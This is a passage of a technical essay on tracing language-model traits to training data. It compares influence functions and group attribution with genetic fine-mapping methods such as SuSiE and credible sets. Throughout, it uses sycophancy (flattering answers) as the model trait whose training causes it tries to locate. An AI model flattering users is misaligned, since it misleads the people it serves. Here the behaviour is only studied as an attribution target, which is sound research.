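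In a second experiment, Heo and colleagues used the formula to choose training data for the language model Llama-3.1-8B. From about 270,000 instruction examples, they selected the 5% that should help most on a given task. They picked one example at a time, and the pairwise term lowered the ranking of any candidate that overlapped with those already chosen.

The fine-tuned models scored 66.9 on average over seven tasks, compared with 63.0 for random selection and 57.3 for choosing the examples with the highest ordinary influence. The gap was widest on GSM8K, which consists of grade-school math problems, where ordinary influence scored 19 and random selection scored 47. The interaction-aware method scored 53 on this task, but two methods that only look for similar text scored about 58.

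The two influence methods differed only in the pairwise term, so the comparison is strong evidence that ordinary influence did worse because it ignores overlap. A smaller test on handwritten digits supports this. When choosing small subsets, ordinary influence picked examples from just a few of the ten digits, while the new method covered the digits about as evenly as random selection. A list of the examples with the most influence on sycophancy could be similarly repetitive. However, these experiments tested adding useful data, and did not test whether the formula predicts how removing thousands of examples would change a trait.

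#### An earlier second-order correction

Basu, You and Feizi (2019), in *On Second-Order Group Influence Functions for Black-Box Predictions*, had corrected the other approximation, that of how the parameters move. They expanded this movement to second order but kept the target's response linear. The extra term depends on how the curvature of the loss on the removed group differs from the curvature on the whole dataset.

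This method worked well for logistic regression. On handwritten digits, when more than 36% of the data was removed at random, its estimates almost always had a correlation with the retraining results at least 40% higher than that of summed influence. For groups of examples from the same class, the gain was at least 15% at every group size. In a neural network with two hidden layers, both methods underestimated the effects of removal, and neither method's estimates had a significant correlation with them.

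Heo and colleagues found the earlier correction unstable in their tests. When they added it to their own, accuracy either changed little or dropped substantially. They argue that a neural network's parameters need not change smoothly as training examples are given less weight, whereas a target such as test loss does change smoothly with the parameters.

They also describe the earlier method as lacking an analogous pairwise structure, but the formula of Basu and colleagues does contain a pairwise term, which combines the curvature of one example with the gradient of another. The more important difference is that the earlier method corrects for non-additive changes in the parameters, while the newer one corrects for a non-additive response in the trait score.

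### Where local corrections fail

Koh and colleagues show that the error in summed influence has both of these sources, so correcting one can leave the other in place. In the regression version of the 1,000 copies, the trait score is the parameter itself, so H_φ is zero and the pairwise term of Heo and colleagues adds nothing.

Suppose instead that the parameters move in proportion to the number of copies and the score flattens out near its ceiling, which is the case their correction suits best. Starting from 1,000 copies, the estimated and actual changes in the score are:

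| Change to the data | Summed influence | With the pairwise term | Actual change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove 100 copies | −0.0045 | −0.0050 | −0.0050 |
| Remove 900 copies | −0.0408 | −0.0758 | −0.2857 |
| Remove all 1,000 | −0.0454 | −0.0885 | −0.9524 |
| Add 1,000 more | +0.0454 | +0.0022 | +0.0232 |

When 100 copies are removed, the pairwise term eliminates nearly all of the prediction error. When all of the copies are removed, it doubles the predicted drop, but the prediction is still less than a tenth of the actual drop. When another 1,000 copies are added, it overcorrects, reducing the prediction from twice the actual gain to about a tenth of it.

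Adding more terms to the expansion would improve the estimate only slowly. When all 1,000 copies are removed, each new term is 95% as large as the one before, and it takes 48 terms to reach 90% of the true effect. Hu and colleagues show that linear regression has the same structure, where the exact group effect is an infinite series and an expansion of a given order keeps only its first few terms.

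Better estimates of the gradient and curvature would not solve this problem, because both describe the model trained on all the copies. The first two terms predict that the score will fall from 0.95 to 0.86, but a trait whose score falls to zero can have the same gradient and curvature at the starting point as one whose score stops at 0.86.

One alternative is to recalculate the curvature of the training loss without the group and take a single step towards the new solution. Koh and colleagues found that this one-step Newton approximation was close to the actual effect on most of the datasets they tried. In the regression version of the 1,000-copies example, it gives exactly 0.952. But every group needs its own inverse Hessian, which takes a great deal of computation for a large language model.

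### Scoring groups instead of examples

If near-copies influence the model together, it makes sense to score them together. In *Generalized Group Data Attribution*, Ley, Srinivas and colleagues (2024) divide the training set into groups and give each group one score. They argue that single-example scores may not be meaningful in a dataset of billions of examples, because removing one is unlikely to change the model detectably.

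Their method computes one gradient per group instead of one per example, which made attribution up to 10 to 50 times faster. Grouping also improved pruning. Using TracIn, a simplified influence method that ignores curvature, they removed the 75% of training examples that seemed least important and retrained. On QNLI, a set of questions paired with sentences, accuracy was 83% when they scored groups of 1,024 and 46% when they scored single examples. On handwritten digits, accuracy was 96% with groups and 86% with single examples.

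A group's influence score is still the sum of its members' scores, because its gradient is the sum of their gradients. A single group containing all 1,000 copies would get a score of 0.045. To find the true effect of 0.952, a developer would have to retrain without the group, which takes one training run per group instead of one per example.

The results also depend heavily on how the groups are formed. Ley and colleagues got the best results by clustering examples with similar gradients. When they formed groups of 64 at random, about half the examples in even the highest-scoring groups had positive influence and half had negative. The highest-scoring gradient cluster of the same size contained only examples with positive influence.

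Scoring training examples in large groups can make the ones a developer is looking for harder to find. When Ley and colleagues used one influence method to find mislabeled examples in QNLI, its detection score was 0.67 for single examples, 0.61 for groups of 64 and 0.51 for groups of 256, where 0.5 is no better than chance. But on photographs, larger groups slightly improved detection with some methods.

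Retraining does not help if the groups split up the near-copies. Suppose a developer divides the 1,000 copies into two groups of 500 and retrains without each group in turn. Removing either group lowers the sycophancy score by only 0.043, because the other 500 copies keep it at 0.909. Even removing 950 copies eliminates less than half of the effect, because the remaining 50 still produce a score of 0.5.

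This is a particular risk for sycophancy, because the same kind of praise can appear in answers about poems, business plans and computer code. Grouping the data by subject would spread the redundant examples over many groups, so removing any one group would change little. Grouping by style, for instance by each answer's projection onto a praise direction, would be more likely to keep the redundant examples together. Geneticists also have to separate causes that tend to occur together, and they use the data to form such groups, called credible sets.

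## How geneticists locate causes among correlated predictors

Fine-mapping is a set of statistical methods for finding which genetic variants affect an outcome, such as height or a disease, when many candidates are almost perfectly correlated. Near-copies in a training set are correlated in much the same way. A variant is a position in human DNA where people differ. Each person has zero, one or two copies of a given version, and geneticists use this count as a predictor.

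Geneticists usually begin with a genome-wide association study, which tests each variant separately for association with an outcome. These studies have linked thousands of variants to diseases and other outcomes. Many of these variants probably have no effect themselves, as Li and Zhou explain in *Towards improved fine-mapping of candidate causal variants* (2025). Parents pass on DNA in long stretches, so neighboring variants tend to stay together over many generations. Geneticists call the resulting correlation linkage disequilibrium. If one variant raises the risk of a disease, its harmless neighbors also correlate with the disease, because mostly the same people carry them.

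Correlations between genetic variants are often very strong. Wang, Sarkar and colleagues (2020), in *A simple new approach to variable selection in regression*, used genetic data from 574 people and found that a typical variant had a correlation above 0.9 with eight others. The average was 26, because some variants had hundreds of such correlations.

### Marginal and joint effects

The marginal effect of a variant is the slope in a regression of the outcome on that variant alone. Its joint effect is its coefficient in a regression on all p variants in the region:

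y = b₁x₁ + b₂x₂ + … + bₚxₚ + e

Here y is the outcome, the x's are the variants, the b's are their joint effects and e is everything else that affects the outcome. *Single-cell genomics improves the discovery of risk variants and genes* describes how joint effects differ from the effects estimated in single-variant tests. When only one variant has an effect, its neighbors still look associated in single-variant tests, but the association disappears once the regression includes the causal variant.

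If all variants are scaled to have the same variance, the marginal effect of variant j is a sum over all the variants k in the region, where r is the correlation between two variants:

marginal effect of j = Σ rⱼₖbₖ

Suppose one variant has a joint effect of 0.10, its neighbor has none, and their correlation is 0.9. The harmless neighbor then has a marginal effect of 0.09. A harmless variant can even have the largest marginal effect in the region. Suppose two causal variants are uncorrelated with each other and each has a joint effect of 0.10. A harmless variant that has a correlation of 0.6 with each of them has a marginal effect of 0.12.

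Stepwise selection, a common way to look for several causes, can fail when variants are correlated. It picks the variant with the strongest association, adjusts for it, picks the next strongest and so on. Li and Zhou give an example with five variants, in which the third and fifth are causal but the fourth, which is not, has the strongest association. Stepwise selection picks the fourth and then the fifth. It misses the third, which adds too little once the fourth is in the model.

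A regression on all the variants at once would separate their effects with enough data. However, only people who carry one of two variants without the other provide evidence about which one matters, and such people are rare when the correlation is high. Distinguishing two variants with a correlation of 0.99 takes about 50 times as many people as it would if they were uncorrelated, and at a correlation of 1 it is impossible.

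Wang and colleagues give an example in which variants 1 and 2 are identical in the data, as are variants 3 and 4, and only variants 1 and 4 have an effect. With enough data, the right conclusion is that either 1 or 2 has an effect, and so does either 3 or 4. Stepwise selection arbitrarily chooses one variant from each pair. The elastic net, a form of regression that shrinks coefficients, selects all four. Methods that limit the share of false discoveries select none, because it is too uncertain whether any particular variant has an effect.

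### The single-effect model

The single-effect model gives this kind of answer for the simplest case, in which exactly one variant in a region affects the outcome. It needs two numbers for each variant. The prior probability, π, is how likely the variant was to be the causal one before anyone looked at the data. The Bayes factor, BF, is how many times more probable the data are if this variant has an effect than if none does. Yang, Tayeb and colleagues (2025), in *Bayesian variable selection in a Cox proportional hazards model*, give the formula that combines them:

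PIPⱼ = πⱼBFⱼ / Σ πₖBFₖ

PIP stands for posterior inclusion probability, the probability that a variant has a non-zero effect, given the data and the model's assumptions. Suppose a region has four variants with equal priors and Bayes factors of 600, 300, 60 and 40. The priors cancel out and the Bayes factors add up to 1,000:

| Variant | Bayes factor | Inclusion probability | Running total |
|---|---|---|---|
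| A | 600 | 0.60 | 0.60 |
| B | 300 | 0.30 | 0.90 |
| C | 60 | 0.06 | 0.96 |
| D | 40 | 0.04 | 1.00 |

To build a 95% credible set, a geneticist adds variants from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches 95%. Here the set is A, B and C.

Bayes factors come from a separate regression for each variant. A standard approximation uses the variant's z-score, which is its estimated marginal effect divided by the standard error s of that estimate:

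BF ≈ √(s² / (σ₀² + s²)) × exp(½z² × σ₀² / (σ₀² + s²))

Here σ₀² is the variance of effect sizes that the geneticist expects in advance. If σ₀² is nine times s², z-scores of 4.1, 3.9, 3.4 and 3.3 give approximately the Bayes factors in the table. A is twice as probable as B because their z-scores differ by 0.2, and chance could easily produce that difference.

Variants can have different priors. *Functionally-informed fine-mapping and polygenic localization of complex trait heritability* (Weissbrod, Hormozdiari and colleagues, 2020) introduced PolyFun, a method that gives a higher prior to variants in parts of the DNA with known functions. If D's prior were ten times that of each other variant, its inclusion probability would rise from 0.04 to 0.29, and the 95% credible set would become A, D and B.

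The inclusion probabilities add up to 1 because the model assumes that one variant has an effect. If all four Bayes factors were 1, meaning that the data contained no evidence for any of the variants, each variant would still have a probability of 0.25. *Fine Mapping of Type 2 Diabetes Susceptibility Loci* notes that credible sets of this kind assume that the study measured the causal variant and that the region has only one.

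### How SuSiE handles several effects

Wang and colleagues extended the single-effect model to regions with several causal variants. Their method, SuSiE, is short for "sum of single effects". It writes the full list of joint effects, b, as a sum of L lists, each with exactly one non-zero entry:

b = b⁽¹⁾ + b⁽²⁾ + … + b⁽ᴸ⁾

Fitting all L effects at once would be difficult, but fitting one is easy if the others are known. SuSiE therefore works through them in turn:

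1. Set all L effects to zero.
2. Choose one effect, l, and subtract from the outcome what the other effects currently predict.
3. Fit the single-effect model to the remainder. This gives each variant j a probability, γₗⱼ, of being the one behind effect l, and an estimate of how large its effect would be.
4. Multiply each probability by its estimated size to get the average contribution of each variant, and use these averages when fitting the other effects.
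5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 for every effect until the estimates stop changing.

In the four-variant example, suppose variant 1 has the larger effect. The first fit gives variants 1 and 2 a probability of about 0.5 each. Because the two are identical, splitting the effect equally between them predicts the outcome as well as assigning it all to variant 1. After SuSiE subtracts this prediction, the next fit gives variants 3 and 4 a probability of about 0.5 each.

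Unlike stepwise selection, SuSiE can correct an early mistake. Wang and colleagues simulated a region of 1,000 variants, two of them causal, in which a non-causal variant had the strongest marginal association. After one round, SuSiE had a credible set that contained this variant and neither causal one. After ten rounds, it had two credible sets, of 3 and 37 variants. Each contained one of the causal variants, and neither contained the variant with the strongest marginal association.

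SuSiE is also fast. On simulated data with three causal variants, it took 0.64 seconds on average, while CAVIAR, which evaluates every possible combination up to a set number of causal variants, took about 48 minutes. Zou, Carbonetto and colleagues (2022), in *Fine-mapping from summary data with the “Sum of Single Effects” model*, showed how to fit SuSiE without data on individual people, using the variants' z-scores and the correlations between the variants.

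SuSiE is fast because it uses an approximation that treats the L effects as independent given the data, but it can settle on a poor solution. Wang and colleagues demonstrated this with a series of measurements whose average shifts and soon shifts back. Adding either shift alone makes the fit worse, so SuSiE, which changes one effect at a time, found neither. They also had trouble fitting the model well when many predictors mattered, such as 200 out of 1,000.

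#### Inclusion probabilities and purity

A variant can have some probability of being behind each of the L effects. Its overall inclusion probability is the chance that it is behind at least one:

PIPⱼ = 1 − ∏(1 − γₗⱼ)

The product runs over all L effects. A variant with a probability of 0.6 for one effect, 0.1 for another and 0 for the rest has a PIP of 1 − 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.64.

SuSiE builds a separate credible set for each effect from that effect's own probabilities. In the four-variant example, the credible sets {1, 2} and {3, 4} show that variants 1 and 2 are alternatives to each other, which the PIPs don't reveal because all four are about 0.5.

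No one knows the true number of effects in advance, so users set L higher than they expect to need, often to 10. SuSiE then spreads the surplus effects over many variants. An effect spread evenly over 1,000 variants barely changes their PIPs, but its 95% credible set has 950 members and is useless. Wang and colleagues therefore discard sets with a purity below 0.5, where purity is the lowest absolute correlation between any two variants in the set. The choice of threshold mattered little, because most sets had a purity either above 0.95 or below 0.05.

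### What a credible set means

A 95% credible set has at least a 95% probability of containing at least one variant with a non-zero effect, given the data and the model's assumptions. Most variants in the set may have no effect. Each of the 37 variants in the set above had a low PIP, but the evidence that at least one had an effect was strong.

Earlier researchers used the term "credible set" for a set that contains every causal variant with 95% probability. Wang and colleagues argue that no method can produce such a set without strong assumptions, because finite data cannot rule out a tiny effect for any variant. For the same reason, a variant outside every credible set may still have an effect.

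The probability also depends on how accurate the model is. Dasgupta and Staerk (2026) note in *Prescreen, Then Subsample* that SuSiE's probability holds under the method's approximation. If the study did not measure the causal variant, no credible set can include it, and a set may contain correlated neighbors instead. Li and Zhou add that "causal" here has a statistical meaning. The variants in a set are likely to explain the observed association, but an uncontrolled confounder could still be responsible, and only experiments can show a biological mechanism.

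### How often credible sets are right

The coverage of a method is the share of its credible sets that contain a causal variant. Wang and colleagues measured it on 6,000 simulated datasets, which combined real genetic data with artificial outcomes so that they knew the right answers. They also measured power, the share of causal variants that were in a credible set:

| Causal variants in the region | Coverage | Power | Median size of a set |
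|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 3 |
| 2 | 0.95 | 0.67 | 4 |
| 3 | 0.93 | 0.52 | 6 |
| 4 | 0.92 | 0.45 | 6 |
| 5 | 0.90 | 0.37 | 7 |

Coverage fell only slightly below 95% as the number of causal variants rose, but power fell by more than half. However many causal variants there were, together they explained between 5% and 40% of the variation in the outcome, so each effect was smaller when there were more of them. With five causal variants, the sets that SuSiE reported still usually contained a causal variant, but they missed 63% of the causal variants overall.

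Wang and colleagues also tried a method that arranges the variants in a hierarchy of clusters and then tests which clusters matter. With five causal variants, its groups had a median size of 54, compared with 7 for SuSiE. They attribute much of the difference to the hierarchy, because genetic variants do not fall into natural nested groups. If the clustering puts variants 2 and 3 together, the method cannot report that the cause is either 1 or 2.

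Weak effects also lead to larger sets. In the simulations of *Evaluating the Performance of Fine-Mapping Strategies at Common Variant GWAS Loci*, the median 95% credible set contained one variant when the association was strong. When it was weaker, the median was 15 variants, and a tenth of the sets had about 100 or more.

Under the single-effect model, the stated probability that a credible set contains the causal variant is often too low. Hutchinson, Watson and Wallace (2020), in *Improving the coverage of credible sets in Bayesian genetic fine-mapping*, simulated a region in which a 90% credible set had eight variants. Over thousands of simulations, such sets contained the causal variant 97% of the time, and four variants would have been enough for 90%. They attribute this to how geneticists choose regions. The model's prior describes effects of all sizes, but geneticists fine-map only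 regions with strong associations, where effects tend to be larger. In studies with little power, sets could contain the causal variant less often than stated.

### Many small effects around a few large ones

These simulations assumed that only a few variants in a region have any effect. Cui, Elzur and colleagues (2024), in *Improving fine-mapping by modeling infinitesimal effects*, tested whether the methods remain reliable on real data, where no one knows the causal variants. They fine-mapped ten measurements, including height and cholesterol, in about 366,000 people from the UK Biobank, a large health database, and again in a random 100,000 of those people. They counted how many variants had a PIP above 0.9 in the smaller group but below 0.1 in the full one.

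This happened to 15% of the high-PIP variants for SuSiE and 12% for FINEMAP, another widely used method. If the PIPs had been accurate, only about 2% of those variants would have been false positives. The variants that failed to replicate were also less likely to lie in DNA with known functions, which suggests that many of them were false positives.

To find the reason, Cui and colleagues simulated several possible problems, including measurement errors, missing causal variants and unusual distributions of effect sizes. None of these made the PIPs unreliable, but including many variants with small effects did. In one simulation, 1% of all variants had small effects that together accounted for 75% of the genetic contribution to the outcome. Only about 80% of the variants with a PIP of at least 0.9 were causal, even counting those with tiny effects, compared with the 97% expected from their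 PIPs.

Small effects mislead the methods because a non-causal variant can be correlated with several causal ones, and its marginal effect then combines theirs. Suppose it has a correlation of 0.3 with each of ten causal variants, which are uncorrelated with one another and have joint effects of 0.01. Its marginal effect is 0.03, three times as large as any of the real effects. A model that allows only a few non-zero effects can explain more of the outcome by assigning an effect to the non-causal variant than to any one of the ten causes.

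### Adding an infinitesimal background

Cui and colleagues modified both methods to allow for many small effects. Their versions, SuSiE-inf and FINEMAP-inf, give each variant two possible effects:

y = X(β + α) + ε

X is the table of everyone's variants. The list β contains a few large effects and zeros elsewhere. The list α, the infinitesimal background, contains a small random effect for every variant, drawn from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance τ². The methods estimate τ² from the data for each region. They report PIPs only for β, so they look for variants with a large effect rather than variants with any effect.

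In the original model, any similarity between people's outcomes that remains after accounting for the few large effects is due to chance. In the model with the background, people with similar DNA in the region also tend to have somewhat similar outcomes, so a variant gets a high PIP only if it explains more than this general similarity would.

In the simulations with many small effects, the new methods' PIPs were closer to the truth, and the methods found almost as many of the large effects as the earlier ones did. On the UK Biobank data, SuSiE-inf's findings failed to replicate substantially less often than SuSiE's. Variants with a high PIP only under SuSiE-inf were also 58% more likely to be in functionally important parts of the DNA than variants with a high PIP only under SuSiE. The equivalent difference for FINEMAP-inf was 38%, which could have been due to chance.

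Another test used only the large effects to predict outcomes in six other groups of people, five of them with different ancestry. On average, estimates from the new methods explained nearly ten times as much additional variation as estimates from the old ones.

However, the new methods locate fewer causes. SuSiE-inf reported 42% fewer credible sets than SuSiE, and the number of variants with a high PIP fell by 16% across the two methods. Some of the lost sets may have been correct. The replication failure rate also stayed higher than in simulations where the model was exactly right, so small effects are probably not the only problem.

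McCreight, Cho and colleagues (2025) propose a compromise called SuSiE-ash in *SuSiE 2.0*. It also allows for background effects of moderate size that are too weak to locate. In their tests against complex backgrounds of small effects, it cut the rate of false discoveries by a factor of 1.5 to 3 without losing power. Stephens Lab's *News and Updates*, which documents the software, places SuSiE-ash's accuracy between that of SuSiE and the more cautious SuSiE-inf.

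### Measuring a total without locating its parts

Geneticists can estimate the total contribution of many small effects without identifying any of them. They estimate heritability (h²), the share of the variation in an outcome that comes from genetic differences between people. When the estimate covers only the variants a study measured, geneticists call it SNP-based heritability, after the most common kind of variant.

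#### Variance components

The variance-component method gives every one of M variants a small random effect with variance h²/M. With the variants and the outcome both scaled to have mean 0 and variance 1, the expected product of two people's outcomes is:

E[yᵢyⱼ] = h² × Aᵢⱼ, where Aᵢⱼ = (1/M) Σ xᵢₖxⱼₖ

Aᵢⱼ is the genetic similarity of people i and j, averaged over all variants. The more heritable the outcome, the more steeply similarity in the outcome rises with genetic similarity. The slope of that relationship is an estimate of h².

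For people who are not close relatives, A is close to zero. If h² is 0.5, a pair with a similarity of 0.01 has an expected product of 0.005, which is tiny compared with the random variation between people. A single pair therefore provides almost no information about h², but 10,000 people form about 50 million pairs. Geneticists often fit the same model by maximum likelihood instead of comparing pairs.

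#### LD score regression

LD score regression estimates the same total from the z-scores of an association study, using the fact that marginal effects include the effects of neighbors. The LD score of variant j is the sum of its squared correlations with all variants, including itself:

ℓⱼ = Σ rⱼₖ²

A variant with a high LD score has many close correlates and so picks up more of the small effects around it. If effects are spread randomly over the genome, the expected squared z-score in a study of N people is:

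E[zⱼ²] = 1 + a + (Nh²/M)ℓⱼ

The 1 is what chance alone would produce. The term a represents confounding, such as differences in ancestry, which tends to raise the squared z-scores of all variants by a similar amount whatever their LD scores. Regressing the squared z-scores on the LD scores separates confounding from heritability, because confounding raises the intercept and heritability determines the slope.

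For example, in a study with 100,000 people, a million variants, a heritability of 0.5 and no confounding, the slope is 0.05. Variants with an LD score of 20 then have an average squared z-score of 2, and those with an LD score of 100 have an average of 6. Many of these variants would be far too weakly associated to pass a significance test individually.

Both methods depend on assumptions about how effects are distributed. For instance, if variants with many close correlates tend to have smaller effects, the slope in LD score regression will understate heritability.

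### How polygenic human traits are

An outcome is polygenic if many variants contribute to it. A heritability estimate alone does not show this, because ten uncorrelated variants that each explain 5% of the variation give a heritability of 0.5, and so do a million that each explain 0.00005%. Geneticists find evidence for polygenicity by comparing total heritability with the part they can trace to specific variants.

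Wu, Zheng and colleagues made this comparison for 48 human traits, using a method that fine-maps the whole genome at once. All their credible sets together explained an average of 18% of the SNP-based heritability, which is the variation in a trait that the measured variants account for. The method could not assign the other 82% to any small group of variants. Nearly a third of the sets were outside the regions where an ordinary association study finds a significant result. Some of the unassigned 82% may come from moderate effects that larger studies will eventually locate, so it does not necessarily all come from tiny effects.

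Wang and colleagues note that the best methods for predicting human traits from DNA allow many or all variants to have effects. They did not expect SuSiE to improve much on these methods.

Traits probably differ in how polygenic they are. In the UK Biobank data, Cui and colleagues estimated the highest background variance τ² for height and the lowest for LDL cholesterol. They caution against reading these estimates directly as a measure of polygenicity, because uncorrected differences in ancestry also raised τ² in their simulations.

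## What a credible set of training examples would mean

A credible set of training examples would be a list that very probably contains at least one cause of a trait. No published work appears to have produced one, or to have otherwise used fine-mapping to trace a model's behavior to its training examples. Dasgupta and Staerk use SuSiE to make training more efficient, but only to choose which variants a model takes as inputs. A separate method then chooses which people's records to train on.

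### Matching the parts

The following construction is an illustration, not an established technique. Fine-mapping needs a table with a row for each person and a column for each variant, plus an outcome for each person. For training data, let each column be a training example and each row a test prompt. The outcome for prompt i is how much the model's sycophancy score on that prompt, φᵢ, changed over a stage of training. The entry for prompt i and example j is the change in φᵢ that a small training step on the example would produce, up to a constant:

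xᵢⱼ = −∇φᵢ(θ)ᵀ ∇L(zⱼ, θ)

This is the influence formula without the curvature. The full correspondence is:

| Genetics | Training data |
|---|---|
| Variant | Training example |
| Person | Test prompt |
| Outcome, such as height | Change in the sycophancy score on that prompt |
| Copies of the variant that a person has | Change that a small step on the example would produce |
| Joint effect of a variant | Weight of the example in explaining the whole change |
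| Correlation between two variants | Cosine similarity between two columns |

The last row uses cosine similarity because the regression has no intercept. An intercept would absorb any rise in sycophancy that is equal across all prompts, and that rise is part of what needs explaining.

Near-copies have almost the same gradient, so their columns are almost identical. The rows that help tell two examples apart are prompts on which the examples change the score by different amounts, just as people who carry one genetic variant without the other help tell the variants apart. No such prompts exist for exact copies, and two answers with the same opening praise, one about a poem and one about a business plan, might differ only on prompts about poetry or business.

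*TRAK* (Park, Georgiev and colleagues, 2023) is a precedent for regression on gradients. It approximates a neural network by a simpler model that takes gradients as inputs, then scores the training examples with a standard formula for logistic regression. But its training examples are the rows of the regression, so they are observations rather than competing causes.

Fine-mapping assumes that most joint effects are exactly zero, which is plausible for the variants in a stretch of DNA but at best an approximation for training examples. Suppose, in this construction, that the gradients never change and developers train with plain gradient steps of a fixed size, using each example once. The change on each prompt is then the step size times the sum of that prompt's row. Every example has the same weight, the step size, and researchers don't need a regression to find it. If they rescale the columns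 to equal length, as geneticists do, an example's joint effect becomes proportional to the original length of its column, and few of these effects would be exactly zero.

The table for sycophancy would also have far fewer rows than a genetic one. A large genetic study has hundreds of thousands of people, while tests of sycophancy often have between a few dozen and a few thousand prompts. Yet Olmo 3's preference data alone would supply about 260,000 columns. Developers can write more prompts, but prompts that resemble existing ones add little information.

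### High scores borrowed from neighbors

The simplest way to score an example in this regression is by its marginal effect, which measures how well its column alone matches the overall change. As in genetics, this score includes the effects of similar columns. Suppose a cluster contains 100 flattering answers, each with a joint effect of 0.002, and any two of them have a similarity of 0.9. The marginal effect of each answer is:

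0.002 + 99 × 0.9 × 0.002 = 0.180

Compare this with an unrelated example that has a larger effect, and with an answer that resembles the cluster but that the model never trained on:

| Example | Joint effect | Marginal effect |
|---|---|---|
| Answer in the cluster | 0.002 | 0.180 |
| Unrelated example | 0.050 | 0.050 |
| Similar answer, never used in training | 0 | 0.180 |

Compared with an answer in the cluster, the unrelated example has 25 times the joint effect but less than a third of the marginal effect. The unused answer scores as highly as the answers that had an effect. Developers could add such decoys to the table to check a scoring method, because they know a decoy's true effect is zero.

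Leave-one-out effects err in the other direction. An exact copy's marginal effect equals the effect of its whole cluster, so the same copies could rank at the top by one measure and at the bottom by the other.

Neighbors can also mask an effect. Stephens Lab's *Fine-mapping with SuSiE-ash and SuSiE-inf* analyzes a simulated dataset of 1,000 people and 5,000 variants, 23 of which have an effect. The variant with the largest effect has a z-score of only −0.41 because correlated variants cancel its signal. Another variant has a z-score of 3.89 despite having no effect.

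### One cause or a thousand

A joint regression is supposed to correct for neighbors, but it has nothing to work with when columns are identical. If 1,000 examples share the column x, their combined contribution is:

b₁x + b₂x + … + b₁₀₀₀x = (b₁ + b₂ + … + b₁₀₀₀)x

The data determine only the sum of the effects. If 1,000 examples have a total effect of 0.5, the data cannot show whether one example accounts for all of it or each contributes 0.0005. More test prompts would give a more precise estimate of the sum but would not help distinguish between these explanations.

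The single-effect model assumes that exactly one example has an effect, so it rules out the second explanation. All 1,000 examples have the same Bayes factor, so with equal priors each gets a posterior probability of 0.001. A 95% credible set then needs 950 of them, and the choice of which 50 to leave out is arbitrary.

SuSiE's safeguards do not catch this. The set passes the purity filter with a perfect score of 1 because its members are identical. Allowing ten effects instead of one does not help, because one effect accounts for the full 0.5 and leaves nothing for the other nine to explain, so SuSiE still reports one credible set. The number of credible sets is the number of signals SuSiE can distinguish, which can be far smaller than the number of causes.

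Formally, the set means that at least one of its members has a non-zero effect, which is still true if all 1,000 examples contribute. But readers who see a probability of 0.001 next to each example may conclude that one example is responsible and the other 999 have no effect.

A different prior would give the opposite impression. If every effect comes from the same normal distribution with mean zero, explanations with a smaller sum of squared effects are more probable. That sum is 0.25 for a single cause and 0.00025 for a thousand equal ones, so this prior strongly favors spreading the effect. Whether the trait looks concentrated or diffuse within the cluster therefore depends entirely on the prior.

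The two explanations make different predictions about removal. If effects simply add up, removing copies at random would change the score as follows:

| Copies removed | If one copy has the whole effect | If all copies contribute equally |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1% chance of a 0.5 drop, otherwise no change | Drop of 0.0005 |
| 500 | 50% chance of a 0.5 drop, otherwise no change | Drop of 0.25 |
| 1,000 | Drop of 0.5 | Drop of 0.5 |

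This experiment is unnecessary for exact copies. Deleting one copy leaves the same dataset as deleting another, apart from the order of the examples, so the two copies must have the same leave-one-out effect, and either both are causes or neither is.

Genetic variants lack this symmetry. Two variants may be perfectly correlated in a study even though they are at different positions in the DNA and only one affects a disease. Spector and Janson (2022), in *Controlled Discovery and Localization of Signals via Bayesian Linear Programming*, argue that such variants represent distinct scientific hypotheses. Finding the causal variant might help to develop a drug, but a variant that is only correlated with it would mislead researchers, however high the correlation.

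Some training examples do resemble variants in this respect. Suppose a model is trained on twenty news reports about the same excavation, and only one gives the age of a skeleton. The reports have similar gradients, but only that one teaches the model the skeleton's age. A credible set of three reports would then be useful, because it would narrow the search for a single source. Flattery is different, because every flattering answer in a cluster can teach the model to flatter.

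### Making the cluster the unit

The most direct fix is to replace the 1,000 columns with one column for the whole cluster. The cluster then gets an inclusion probability close to 1 and an effect of 0.5, and no single example appears responsible.

Grouping works well for exact copies, but near-copies have no natural boundary. If examples A and B have a similarity of 0.9, and so do B and C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.62. Any cutoff will separate some pairs that belong together or join some that do not. Wang and colleagues avoided clustering variants in advance because it requires ad hoc decisions about which variables to group and how many groups to form.

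A cluster's inclusion probability is also a poor guide to its members' contributions, since it would be close to 1 whether all 1,000 answers contribute or only 50 do. Almost any thousand examples will shift a sycophancy score slightly, so the size of a large cluster's effect is more informative than the probability that it has one.

### Adding an infinitesimal background

The second repair assumes that every example may have a small effect and searches only for large effects, as SuSiE-inf does for genetic variants. In principle this suits a diffuse trait. If no example stands out from the background, the method reports no credible set, which is better than reporting a set of 950 examples.

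In the simulation from Stephens Lab, ordinary SuSiE reported five credible sets, four of which contained no causal variant. Raising the purity threshold from 0.5 to 0.8 left three sets, some of which were still false. SuSiE-inf reported one correct set, containing the variant with the largest effect, whose z-score was near zero. SuSiE-ash, a compromise between the two, reported three correct sets but missed that variant. None of the methods found more than a few of the 23 causal variants. This is one dataset, chosen to demonstrate the software, but it illustrates how much the results depend on each method's assumptions about small effects.

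Near-duplicate examples violate the assumption that the small effects are independent. Independent effects with mean 0 and standard deviation τ partly cancel, so the total effect of 1,000 identical columns has a standard deviation of only √1000 × τ, or about 32τ. But copies of the same flattering answer all have effects in the same direction. If each has an effect of τ, the total is 1,000τ, about 32 of those standard deviations from zero.

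The result therefore depends on how the method estimates τ. If it estimates τ mostly from other examples, the cluster will look far too strong for the background, so the method will explain it with one large effect and return the set of 950 again. If the cluster dominates the data, the estimate of τ may rise until the background absorbs the cluster, and the method will return nothing. The assumption is more reasonable in genetics, because different variants can raise or lower an outcome independently.

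### Choosing the resolution from the data

A third repair is to choose the size of each reported group based on the evidence. Spector and Janson call this resolution-adaptive detection. Their method, Bayesian Linear Programming (BLiP), starts with a long list of candidate groups, which may overlap, and the results of a Bayesian model such as SuSiE. The model gives the probability that each group contains at least one cause, and BLiP then selects the groups to report.

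Each group has a weight w, which by default is 1 divided by its size, so narrowing a cause down to one of two variants counts as half a discovery. BLiP maximizes the expected total weight of the true discoveries:

maximize Σ p(G) × w(G) over the selected groups

The selected groups of training examples cannot overlap, and the expected share of them that contain no cause of the trait must not exceed a limit q.

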